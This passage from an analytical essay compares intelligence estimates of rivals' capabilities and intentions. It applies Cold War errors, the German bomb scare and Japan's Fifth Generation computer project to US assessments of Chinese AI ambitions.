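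The directive has several other requirements that bear on China. Analysts must distinguish the information they have from their assumptions and judgments, whether they are writing about capabilities or intentions. They must consider other explanations, especially when an unlikely event would have large effects, and name indicators that would change their minds. In regular reports, they must note any change from earlier judgments. The directive does not tell analysts to put capabilities before intentions.

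### How agencies and leaders read intentions

In practice, intelligence agencies often use capabilities as evidence of intentions. Yarhi-Milo examined British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

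She tested rival accounts of how governments judge an adversary's long-term plans. In one, observers look mainly at changes in its military strength. In another, they look at other actions that require a sacrifice, such as signing a binding treaty or withdrawing from a foreign war. Her own account, that people in different jobs notice different things, fitted the cases better than either.

Intelligence agencies inferred an adversary's intentions from its military inventory. They spend most of their effort counting forces and weapons, which they can track over time and present as numbers. Since no one has a simple method for predicting intentions, the agencies rely on what they know best. Political leaders relied more on their existing beliefs about the adversary and on vivid impressions, such as those from meeting its leaders in person. They could discount a costly signal if it didn't fit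 those beliefs. A hawkish leader, for example, might dismiss a real concession as a trick or attribute it to the adversary's economic trouble.

Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who was right, so her study does not show whether agencies or presidents judge intentions better. The cases also do not always show why an agency looked at weapons. Under Carter, the agencies' reports fit her account, but they also fit the simpler idea that military strength is a sensible guide to a rival's plans.

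Still, her finding creates a problem for anyone who combines the two kinds of estimate. Singer's formula for perceived threat multiplies capability by intent, so analysts who infer intent from capability count the same evidence twice. Suppose a rival doubles its stock of AI chips and analysts therefore double their estimate of its intent. The perceived threat rises fourfold, although the only new evidence is the chips. Leaders pose a different problem, because a signal that should show whether a rival is racing works only if they are prepared to believe it.

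### Chinese AI in the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

US intelligence agencies give Congress a public report each year on threats to the United States, mainly those of the coming year. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that the March 2026 edition treated AI far more prominently than the previous two. Even so, the edition's passage on Chinese AI is only a few lines long. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and wrote that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". It added that China was spreading the use of AI at home and abroad, drawing on its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

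The assessment does not mention AGI and makes no finding on whether China is racing to build it. Its sentence about 2030 refers to global leadership in AI, which the agencies did not define. A country could become the global leader by selling the most widely used models or by putting AI into the most factories, so both sides of the argument about AGI can quote the sentence.

The phrase "most capable competitor" is a loose judgment about capability. It ranks China above other competitors but does not specify how far China trails the United States or what China could build by a given date. Smith considered a capability to be a course of action, and the phrase does not name one. He noticed that writers of estimates liked the word "capability" for its "pleasing air of technicality and precision".

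The claim that China "aims to displace" the United States is a judgment about intention. The agencies gave no likelihood, confidence level or source for it, so readers cannot tell whether it rests on a published plan, a secret document or an inference from Chinese spending. If it rests on a published plan, the agencies are reporting a stated intention, and planners should weigh it as one.

The agencies had been more careful in the 2025 edition, where they wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. On ODNI's scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%. The 2026 edition omits the qualifier without explanation, so readers cannot know whether the agencies had become more certain or had just shortened the sentence. ODNI lets agencies adapt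 its standards to the purpose of each report, and a public summary cannot reveal secret sources, but the agencies use "probably" and "almost certainly" freely on other subjects in the same edition.

The assessment does not estimate China's chances of success, which are separate from its aims. Such an estimate would have to weigh both countries' efforts, because China's chances depend partly on what American companies do. Tulsi Gabbard, who presented the assessment to the Senate as Director of National Intelligence, repeated the claim about 2030 in her opening statement (ODNI, 2026). She then raised the possibility that China "does completely overtake the U.S." but did not say how likely that was.

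The agencies separated capabilities from intentions more clearly on Taiwan. They wrote that China's military was still developing the means to take the island by force "if directed to do so", and was probably making steady but uneven progress. They judged separately that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. They also listed factors that would affect the decision, including the readiness of China's forces and whether the United States would intervene. They similarly judged that, before the war that began in February 2026, Iran had space rockets from which it could develop an intercontinental missile by 2035 "should Tehran decide to do so".

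An estimate of Chinese AI could take the same form, giving China's breakout time and, separately, the probability that China had decided to attempt a breakout. It would also list the signs that should change either figure, such as a sudden concentration of chips in one laboratory. A planner could then prepare for the estimated breakout time while watching for changes in the probability.

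## Cold War estimates that went wrong

From 1950 until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American intelligence agencies repeatedly estimated its capabilities and intentions. Many of these estimates are now public, so historians can compare them with what happened. The table sorts the best-known errors, including one Soviet error, by whether the estimators misjudged capability or intention, and in which direction. An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile, which can carry a nuclear warhead from one superpower to the other.

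| Estimate | Outcome | Error | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap, 1955–57: 700–800 Soviet heavy bombers | About 150, plus some 50 tankers | Capability too high | Assumed that the Soviets wanted an American kind of air force |
| Missile gap, 1957: up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 | Capability too high | Assumed production at full speed |
| 1964 forecast: 400–700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970 | About 1,200 | Capability too low | Assumed that the Soviets would not try to match American numbers |
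| Cuba, September 1962: Soviet missiles unlikely | A spy plane photographed them in October | Intention too benign | Assumed that Soviet leaders saw the risks as the analysts did |
| Team B, 1976: Soviets may expect military superiority within ten years | Soviet spending slowed, and deep cuts followed | Intention too hostile | Treated the build-up, and even missing evidence, as signs of aggression |
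| Soviet alert, 1981–83: NATO may be planning a surprise attack | No attack | Intention too hostile | Asked officers abroad to look for signs of an attack |

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often estimates fail. A CIA officer once tried to calculate an accuracy score for nearly twenty years of National Intelligence Estimates and found it impossible. According to the CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*, this would require checking at least 25,000 judgments. The failures are more useful for tracing where errors came from and asking whether planning against capabilities would have prevented them.

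### Weapons the Soviet Union never built

In the mid-1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in intercontinental heavy bombers. The National Intelligence Estimates of 1955 to 1957 projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800. Garthoff reports in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as refueling tankers. Analysts knew little about Soviet aircraft production and filled the gaps with assumptions about what the Soviet air force would need. By 1958 the CIA had lowered the forecast, partly by studying U-2 spy plane photographs of aircraft factories.

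The agencies were wrong mainly about which weapons Soviet leaders wanted. Soviet factories could produce bombers in large numbers, but the agencies expected the force of medium bombers, which had a shorter range, to level off at about 700 by 1958. By 1960 it was more than twice that size. The agencies later underestimated the medium- and intermediate-range missile force too, forecasting 250 launchers against an eventual 709. American analysts thought mainly about attacks between continents and assumed that Soviet planners did too, but Soviet planners worried about the enemy forces near their borders in Europe and Asia.

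The next error was the missile gap, an overestimate of the Soviet ICBM force. In National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) issued between 1954 and March 1957, US agencies predicted that the first Soviet ICBMs would enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was close to right. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October, the agencies moved the date up to 1958 or 1959. In December, NIE 11-10-57 allowed for up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961. A later NIE lowered the range to between 140 and 200, and every agency agreed that more than 200 was unlikely. The Soviet Union had four in mid-1961, so even the low end of that range was 35 times the actual number.

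Garthoff blames the errors on a lack of information and a habit of leaning towards the worst case, which the estimators thought prudent. They did not know how well the missile tests had gone, how many missiles the factories could make, or whether Soviet leaders intended to make them as fast as possible. When the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958–59, Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile worked and was being deployed. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly suspected unsolved problems. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that Soviet leaders had deployed only a handful of their bulky first ICBM and were waiting for a better one. In 1960 the estimators had allowed for as many as 700 ICBMs by mid-1963. A new *National Intelligence Estimate* cut that to between 75 and 125. *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989* counts 80 at the end of 1963.

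The size of a future missile force depends on how fast factories can build missiles and how much of that capacity leaders choose to use. Suppose Soviet factories could have built 125 ICBMs a year. Four years at full capacity would have produced 500, and four years at a tenth of capacity only 50. "The Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961" might then have been a sound claim about capability. "The Soviet Union will have 500" also requires a forecast of what Soviet leaders will decide, and readers can easily confuse the two claims when an estimate says "up to 500". Forecasts of Chinese AI can similarly mix up what China could build with what it will build.

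The strict version of the maxim, which ignores intentions, would not have prevented the mistaken belief in a missile gap. The estimators more or less assumed that the Soviet Union would build missiles as fast as it could, which is an assumption about intentions. The weak version, which judges a rival by its conduct, would have worked better, because the long pause in Soviet missile testing and the lack of launch sites both suggested a slower buildup.

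But under the weak version, planners are also supposed to discount what a rival says, and in one case the rival's statement was more accurate than the estimate. In January 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his armed forces had 3,624,000 men. The US National Intelligence Estimate at the time put the figure at 4,325,000. The CIA pressed the American military services to justify their numbers in detail, but in many cases they could not, and the agencies eventually agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct".

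### The low forecasts of the 1960s

After the missile gap, the agencies underestimated Soviet ICBM deployment by about as much as they had overestimated it in the 1950s, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, part of a collection of declassified estimates. They had failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force.

In the CIA's National Intelligence Estimate *NIE 11-8-64* (1964), the agencies wrote that they did not believe the Soviet Union aimed to match American numbers. They reasoned that the United States would detect the attempt and match or outdo it, and that the Soviet economy limited what its leaders could spend. The estimate forecast 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970. The agencies considered 700 likely only if the Soviets began deploying a new, small ICBM rapidly in about 1967. During 1967 the Soviet force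 grew from 333 launchers to 701.

Garthoff finds the assumption hard to understand. The United States had itself decided that deterrence required more than 1,000 ICBMs, so it should have been easy to imagine Soviet leaders wanting as many. The analysts had made the opposite mistake in the 1950s, when they assumed that the Soviets shared American priorities.

Garthoff treats the forecasts of 1963 to 1968 as a single run of underestimates, but the year-end counts by Norris and Cochran give a more mixed result. In the table below, the mid-year figures are averages of the two nearest year-end counts.

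| Year of estimate | Forecast of ICBM launchers | Approximate outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 980 | Too low |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,210 | Too low |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,590 | Too low |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,560 | Too low |
| 1967 | 1,000–1,300 by 1972 | 1,550 at year end | Too low |
| 1967 | 1,000–1,500 by 1977 | 1,430 at year end | Within range |
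| 1968 | 1,100–1,500 by 1978 | 1,400 at year end | Within range |

Two of Garthoff's figures also need correcting. He gives 858 launchers for mid-1969, but *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces*, the NIE of October 1968, already counted about 900. He probably dated his figure a year too late, which makes the forecasts look better than they were. His figure for mid-1970, 1,371, makes them look worse, because it comes from an NIE issued that November, after several more months of construction. Neither error changes the verdict on the estimates of 1963 to 1966. The five-year forecast of 1967 also failed, since the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* counted 1,527 launchers in October 1972.

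The ten-year forecasts of 1967 and 1968 were right for their final dates, but partly by luck. The force passed 1,500 in 1971 and stayed above that for several years. A 1972 arms control agreement capped it, and the Soviet Union retired some of its land-based missiles while roughly doubling the number on submarines. The forecasters had not foreseen the peak or the agreement.

Planning against capabilities would have helped in 1964, when the top of the forecast was about 500 missiles too low. A planner who considered only how many launchers the Soviet Union could build, and not how many it would want, would have had no reason to stop at 700. But the same approach had produced an error of similar size in the 1957 forecast, the top of which was 496 missiles too high.

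Better spying could not have corrected both errors. Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* describes how, between 1947 and 1970, most of the effort to improve American intelligence went into collecting evidence, with the U-2 and then spy satellites, and little went into methods of analysis. Photographs disproved the missile gap because they could show that the supposed Soviet launchers did not exist, but no photograph taken in 1964 could have shown launchers that Soviet leaders had not yet ordered.

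### Missiles in Cuba

Soviet deliveries of military supplies to Cuba rose steeply in 1962, and on 19 September US intelligence agencies issued Special NIE 85-3-62 to explain why. They concluded that the Soviet Union valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was strengthening the island's defences to deter the United States from trying to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. They thought a base for offensive weapons might defeat that purpose by provoking an American invasion. They considered nuclear missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba, and wrote that these would bring the Soviet Union "considerable military advantage" but would be incompatible with its past practice and present policy. On 14 October a U-2 photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba.

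Sherman Kent, whose board had produced the estimate, accepted that its conclusion was wrong but thought its method was sound. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), he pointed out that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed the reports from observers in Cuba and found eight that could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought no more than three should have made the analysts hesitate, and none of the three had arrived by 19 September.

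Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from Soviet leaders' caution in earlier crises. They also thought the Soviets must have known that Castro's revolution had outraged Americans. Kent noted that the United States then reacted much as the analysts had expected, so Khrushchev had misread the Americans. The board had missed his decision because it "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

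This defence amounts to admitting that the analysts worked out whether sending missiles would be wise and used the answer to estimate whether Khrushchev would send them. That method is reliable only if the rival is well informed and reasons as the analyst does.

Michael Douglas Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, traces the error to an untested assumption that Soviet leaders understood how angry Americans were about Castro. The analysts essentially expected a Soviet leader to think like a Western politician. Kent speculated that Khrushchev had thought American resolve was weakening. Smith, relying on later historical research, replies that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive, feared losing Cuba to an invasion, and calculated that the Americans would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. The analysts had therefore identified his fear correctly but drawn the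 wrong conclusion from it. Smith thinks that checking the assumption might have led Washington to tell Moscow plainly how it felt, though he leaves open whether that would have changed Khrushchev's mind.

After the failure, Kent still rejected worst-case estimating, which he described as "racking up all the very worst things the adversary is capable of doing". He understood that it tempted estimators because no investigator could later accuse them of overlooking a danger. But he thought their readers would either tire of false alarms and ignore a real warning, take fright and do nothing, or make a drastically wrong decision. He objected equally to estimates that only list what a rival might do, because a planner cannot use them.

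Kent's objection holds against warnings that treat every danger as likely. It is weaker when analysts describe an unlikely but very damaging outcome and label it as unlikely, which Smith says policymakers have increasingly demanded since the mid-1990s. A reader who knows that a warning concerns a one-in-ten chance has less reason to feel misled when nothing happens.

The September estimate already listed missiles, along with light bombers and a submarine base, so a list of Soviet capabilities would not have improved it much. It ranked the submarine base as more likely than the missiles. Preparing for everything on the list would have meant preparing for several things that never came. The conditional version of the maxim fits this case best, because missiles in Cuba would matter so much that the United States had reason to keep photographing the island however improbable they seemed. John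 McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, had argued since August that the Soviets would take the risk, and he did not change his mind when the first photographs showed no missiles. The October flights found the sites before the Soviets had finished them, which limited the harm from misjudging Soviet intentions.

### Team B and the alarms of the 1970s

By the mid-1970s Soviet forces had grown so much that some Americans thought the intelligence agencies were complacent. They had some reason to, since the agencies' forecasts in the previous decade had been too low. Members of a presidential advisory board proposed that outside experts with a more pessimistic view of Soviet aims should see the same secret evidence and write a rival estimate. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The outside experts, led by the historian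 Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

Team B reported that the Soviet Union was preparing for a third world war "as if it were unavoidable". It thought Soviet leaders might expect to be strong enough within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. Garthoff, a severe critic, concludes that virtually all of Team B's objections to the official estimates proved wrong. Team B expected 500 of the new Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It expected a mobile missile defence system that never appeared. It also denied that the civilian economy was holding back Soviet strategic forces, although Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending.

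Team B made a more basic error about submarines. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect them other than by sound, and Team B regarded this lack of evidence as ominous. But if discovering such a programme would have raised the estimate of danger, looking for one and finding nothing should have lowered it, if only slightly.

Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect on later NIEs, which were too high for other reasons. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how the argument moved from how much missile payload each side would have left after a first strike to the fear that a first strike could destroy America's land-based missiles. In 1978 the agencies expected those missiles to become vulnerable by 1980–81. The agencies later found that they had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and by the mid-1980s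 they had moved the date to the early 1990s.

The NIEs also overestimated the pace of Soviet modernisation every year from 1974 to 1986. CIA analysts noticed the pattern in 1982. Each projected programme was plausible alone, but together they would have required a huge and very unlikely increase in spending. Abbot Smith had told analysts in the 1950s to check which capabilities a state could use at the same time, but the agencies had not applied that check to Soviet budgets.

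A planner who ignored intentions would have set aside much of Team B's report, which was mainly about Soviet aims. That would have helped only if the planner also had a sound measure of capability. Those who warned of Soviet superiority often counted missiles and bombers, and by that measure the Soviet Union overtook the United States in 1973. But in 1980 the United States still had about 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. The NIEs regularly stated, without dissent, that Soviet leaders lacked forces that could make them confident of surviving and winning a nuclear war. Because this was a judgment of net capability, it was reassuring even to someone who believed the worst about Soviet aims.

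The agencies were also slow to recognise friendlier intentions. On 1 December 1988 an NIE reported no convincing evidence that the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev was making basic changes in its approach to nuclear war. Less than a week later Gorbachev announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 men and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. CIA analysts had written in June that there was a good chance of such cuts by the end of the decade, but the agencies could not agree to include much of this thinking in their joint estimates.

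### The Soviet war scare of 1983

Soviet intelligence also overestimated its rival's hostility. In 1981 it began an alert against a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and NATO. According to Garthoff, the alert lasted through much of the decade and peaked in late 1983. The effort to collect warning signs was called Operation RYaN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Moscow sent KGB officers lists of things to watch for, such as lights burning late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that colleagues who did not expect a war reported alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them.

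In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet forces responded with unusual precautions, including putting some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Experts still disagree about how dangerous this was. In May 1984 a US Special National Intelligence Estimate judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. A 1990 review by the president's advisory board on intelligence found that judgment overconfident, because at least some Soviet leaders seemed to have been truly afraid. In 2020 the historian Simon Miles, who used archives from the Soviet Union's former allies, argued that Soviet leaders never mistook the exercise for preparations to attack. There is much stronger evidence that the Soviet Union was on alert than that it came close to striking first.

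Planning against capabilities rather than stated intentions would probably have made the Soviet side more afraid. NATO was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets within minutes, so a planner in Moscow who looked only at capabilities had good reason to fear a surprise attack. Reliable evidence that the West did not intend to attack would have calmed such a planner, but Operation RYaN was badly designed to supply that evidence because it gave officers little reason to report signs of peace.

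### What Gates concluded from the record

In the early 1970s Robert Gates, a CIA analyst who later ran the agency and then the Defense Department, reviewed the agency's predictions of Soviet behaviour in *The Prediction of Soviet Intentions*. He called its assessments of military and economic capabilities "remarkably accurate" and its record on intentions poor. Intelligence agencies had failed to foresee the missiles in Cuba, the Berlin Wall, Khrushchev's fall and the timing of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. His praise for the capability estimates fits the counts of existing weapons, which became good once satellites were in use, but not the forecasts of future forces, which depended on decisions Soviet leaders had yet to make.

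Gates thought secrecy was only part of the difficulty, because there was often no plan to discover. Soviet leaders spent most of their time on immediate problems. Some policies drifted until events forced a change, and others came out of bargains between factions. Analysts would learn a pattern of behaviour and then notice too late that it had changed. Gates made the same mistake himself. According to Garthoff, he wrote a memorandum in November 1987, when he was the CIA's deputy director, stressing the enduring features of the Soviet regime and the long struggle ahead. Gorbachev announced his cuts about a year later.

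He did offer one dependable rule: a state without the means to do something does not intend to do it soon. If the Soviet Union had no troops on the Chinese border, it was not about to launch a large ground attack there. But having the means does not show that a state intends to use them. In 1969 some analysts expected the Soviet Union to attack China because it was able to, but it did not. Garthoff's history describes similar cases. The agencies watched Soviet forces gather before the interventions in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and again around Poland in 1980 and 1981, but could not tell whether Soviet leaders would use them. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan but not Poland, so a planner who inferred intention from capability would have predicted four invasions, two of which did not happen.

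By this rule, evidence about China's compute is most informative when it shows a shortage, because a country that cannot train a frontier model is not about to build AGI, whatever its leaders say. But nobody knows how much compute AGI requires, so a planner cannot be sure what counts as a shortage.

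## Technology scares: the German atomic bomb and Japan's Fifth Generation computers

At least twice, the United States has built up a large research programme because it feared that a rival would master a technology first, and then found that the rival was far behind. It feared Nazi Germany's work on the atomic bomb in 1942 and Japan's work on AI in 1983. Such fears are not always wrong. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, about four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely.

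### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, and it gained control of uranium mines when it occupied Czechoslovakia. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling Czech uranium. Several physicists who pressed for an American bomb were refugees and knew from experience how good their German colleagues were. They knew Germany had scientists and uranium, but they did not know what it had decided to do with them.

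By early 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. In June Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who kept funding reactor work but did not start an industrial programme to make a bomb. That summer the US Army took charge of the American project and began to turn it into an industrial programme.

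American officials took more than two years to learn this. The Alsos mission, a team of Allied soldiers and scientists formed in late 1943, followed the armies through Italy, France and Germany to look for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg in November 1944 it found a German physicist's papers, which convinced Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, that Germany had no bomb and could not build one soon. The next spring the mission dismantled an experimental German reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction, something the Americans had achieved in December 1942.

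The American project continued anyway. It was within a year of producing a bomb, the war with Japan was still going on, and some officials expected the weapon to give the United States leverage over the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned once he learned that Germany was no longer a threat, but almost nobody else did.

Starting the project was reasonable because a bomb took years to build, coming second could have been catastrophic, and nobody outside Germany could rule out a German effort. Fear of Germany had started the project, but by the time good evidence about Germany arrived, the project had acquired other purposes, so the evidence had little effect on it.

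### What Japan announced

In 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began planning the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. Engineers had built earlier generations of computers from vacuum tubes, then transistors, then chips with more and more components. The fifth generation was supposed to work differently. MITI presented the plan to foreign researchers in October 1981, and in 1982 the government and Japanese companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry it out.

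The planners wanted machines for knowledge processing, which meant reasoning from stored facts to do tasks such as giving expert advice or understanding ordinary language. Their method was logic programming, in which a person gives the computer facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions, and the computer works out what follows. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, it can infer that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. Harder questions might require millions of such inferences, so the planners wanted about a thousand processors working at once, an approach known as massively parallel computing.

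*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives the Japanese project's target as between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second. Kahaner was an American mathematician working for the US Navy's research office in Tokyo. A typical workstation of the early 1980s could make about 100,000 inferences a second. A thousand processors of that speed could have reached the lower target, but only if they could share the work without constantly waiting for one another. Getting them to do so was the main technical problem.

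MITI spent about 8 billion yen on the Fifth Generation project in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four and 25 billion in the last four. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a total of 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million, and a staff of about 100 young engineers. The dollar figure reflects the strong yen of the early 1990s; at the 1982 rate of about 250 yen to the dollar, it would be about $217 million. The project's annual spending was always less than 1% of what Japan's electronics industry spent on research and development.

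MITI's planners said they wanted Japan to move from catching up with Western computers to making original contributions to science, and to accept the risks this involved. They published results and invited foreign institutes to take part.

### How a research plan became a threat

Much of the alarm in Congress came from *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. After visiting Japan, they argued that it was about to take over AI, another American invention, while the United States failed to see the danger. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little", while members of Congress took him very seriously. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". He also recommended the Defense Advanced Research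 Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military research agency that had funded his work for years, as one of the bodies that could respond to Japan.

In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, that the agency seemed indifferent to Japan. Battista pointed to what Japanese companies had done to the American car industry and said computers would be next. Cooper had asked for $50 million to start a new computing programme, and Battista urged him to spend much more.

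Cooper was not much worried about Japan. He and Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, had visited and come back thinking that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. But the threat helped them get money. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper said later, and he added that he had made the trip specifically to collect material for this argument.

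So this was only partly an intelligence failure. The officials who had looked most closely at the Japanese project had assessed it fairly accurately, but they were seeking funding and had little reason to correct Congress.

### What the responses cost and produced

| Response | Dates | Money | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | 1983–93 | $1 billion | US government, through DARPA |
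| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | From 1983 | About $300 million in eight years | Mainly member companies |
| Alvey programme | 1984–90 | About £350 million | British government and companies |
| ESPRIT, first phase | 1984–88 | About 1.5 billion ECU (the euro's forerunner) | European Community and companies |

President Reagan signed the first funding for Strategic Computing on 8 December 1983. To persuade Congress and the armed forces, Cooper had insisted on building the plan around military products: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. The vehicle was supposed to cover 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The planners estimated that its reasoning software would have to apply 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems applied 50 to 100.

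DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Roland and Shiman judge that the worst disappointments were computer vision and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded their targets, and the navy got two useful planning systems, but the programme never produced the machine intelligence DARPA had promised. By the end of the 1980s DARPA was moving the effort towards faster scientific computers, and Congress did not ask for an accounting.

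American companies organised their own response. William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called industry leaders to a meeting in Florida in early 1982, and nineteen companies had joined the resulting consortium, MCC, by the time it opened in September 1983. IBM and AT&T declined. The members pooled researchers to work on software, computer architecture, design tools and chip packaging. MCC's best-known project, Cyc, was an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge as logical rules, and it later became a separate company. It relied on much the same idea as the Japanese project, that people could make machines intelligent by giving them enough facts and rules.

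Companies that did research together also risked antitrust lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 limited damages to actual losses for ventures that registered. More than 173 had done so by 1991. The Act cost the government very little, and it was useful whether or not Japan's project succeeded.

Japan had invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project. Britain sent a delegation to Tokyo in 1981 but then set up its own programme, Alvey, to support joint research by companies and universities. ESPRIT did the same across the European Community. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, credits the Japanese project with an important influence on how Europe organised research. But more collaboration did not keep the industry independent. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu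 bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker, which it had supplied for years with technology for conventional machines.

### What became of the Fifth Generation

ICOT began with Prolog, an existing logic programming language, but Prolog had no built-in way for many processors to work at the same time, so ICOT's researchers designed a new language, KL1. When several rules could apply to a problem, KL1 made the computer commit to one and drop the others. This made parallel work easier, but programmers lost Prolog's automatic search through the alternatives, which was one of the main attractions of logic programming.

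Ordinary microprocessors improved so quickly that commercial workstations overtook ICOT's specialised machines. By the end of the project, ICOT had given away much of its software, but few people outside ICOT could run the larger programs without one of its machines. MITI therefore funded two more years of work to adapt the software to ordinary computers. In the account that Kahaner reproduces, the computer scientist Koichi Furukawa did not expect the upper target of 1 billion inferences a second to be reached until around 2000.

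The project was productive as research, yielding 382 patents, 2,371 technical reports and memoranda, and 100 software packages by the magazine Tokyo Weekender's count. Bibel, in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. But many of the experts who assessed the project worked on logic programming. Shapiro, an invited evaluator, wrote in *Report* (1992) that the assessment workshop was like "psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, as one speaker after another praised the project and asked them to keep ICOT open. Shapiro was not an outsider either, since his own programming language had influenced ICOT's.

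### Three mistakes about Japan

The alarmed Americans treated Japan's announced goals as a measure of what Japan could do. Comparing the two countries' capabilities would have given them good reason to stay calm. Roland and Shiman point out that in 1981 the United States led every other country in almost all important areas of computer research. MITI's project would also spend only about $33 million in its first three years, less than DARPA requested for the first year of Strategic Computing.

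People usually cite the maxim about capabilities and intentions to warn against trusting a rival's reassurances, but here it would have helped them avoid taking a rival's stated ambitions at face value. MITI had to negotiate the project's budget with the Ministry of Finance every year, which gave it a reason to make the project sound important. The case also qualifies Trager's argument that hostile words deserve attention because they invite countermeasures, since an alarming statement is good evidence only if the speaker expected it to alarm. MITI's announcement did invite countermeasures, but MITI had presented the project as a gift to world science and probably did not see its words as hostile.

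The second mistake was to assume that the chosen technical path would work. Even a machine that met every target would have been of limited use unless people could write down the knowledge it needed, and much of what people know is very hard to turn into rules. Later systems learned to translate and recognise speech mostly from examples. Kahn thought Japan had chosen the wrong path, but his own programme also depended heavily on expert systems. He paid little attention to the personal computer, whose market soon funded far more research than Strategic Computing did. Counting a rival's money and engineers measures its effort but not whether its approach will succeed.

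The Americans also confused commercial rivalry with military rivalry. Japan was an ally with a strong record in cars, televisions and memory chips, and falling behind it would probably mean lost sales and jobs. The two kinds of rivalry overlapped, because American weapons might come to depend on Japanese chips. But an electronic assistant for fighter pilots would do little to help American companies compete in memory chips. Kahn's first proposal, in September 1982, justified the spending by citing competition with Japan. By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the reason, while the main areas of research stayed the same. The bomb project had similarly switched rivals, from Germany to Japan. Evidence about either rival is unlikely to stop a programme that can so easily replace one with the other.

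### Whether the research justified the scare

Defenders of Strategic Computing can argue that it was worth the money even though Japan was never close. It trained researchers, improved speech recognition and expanded a service that made chips designed by university students. It also helped pay for DART, a program that planned military transport in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART alone justified everything the programme spent on AI. They note that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, though they give much of the credit to private companies and other programmes.

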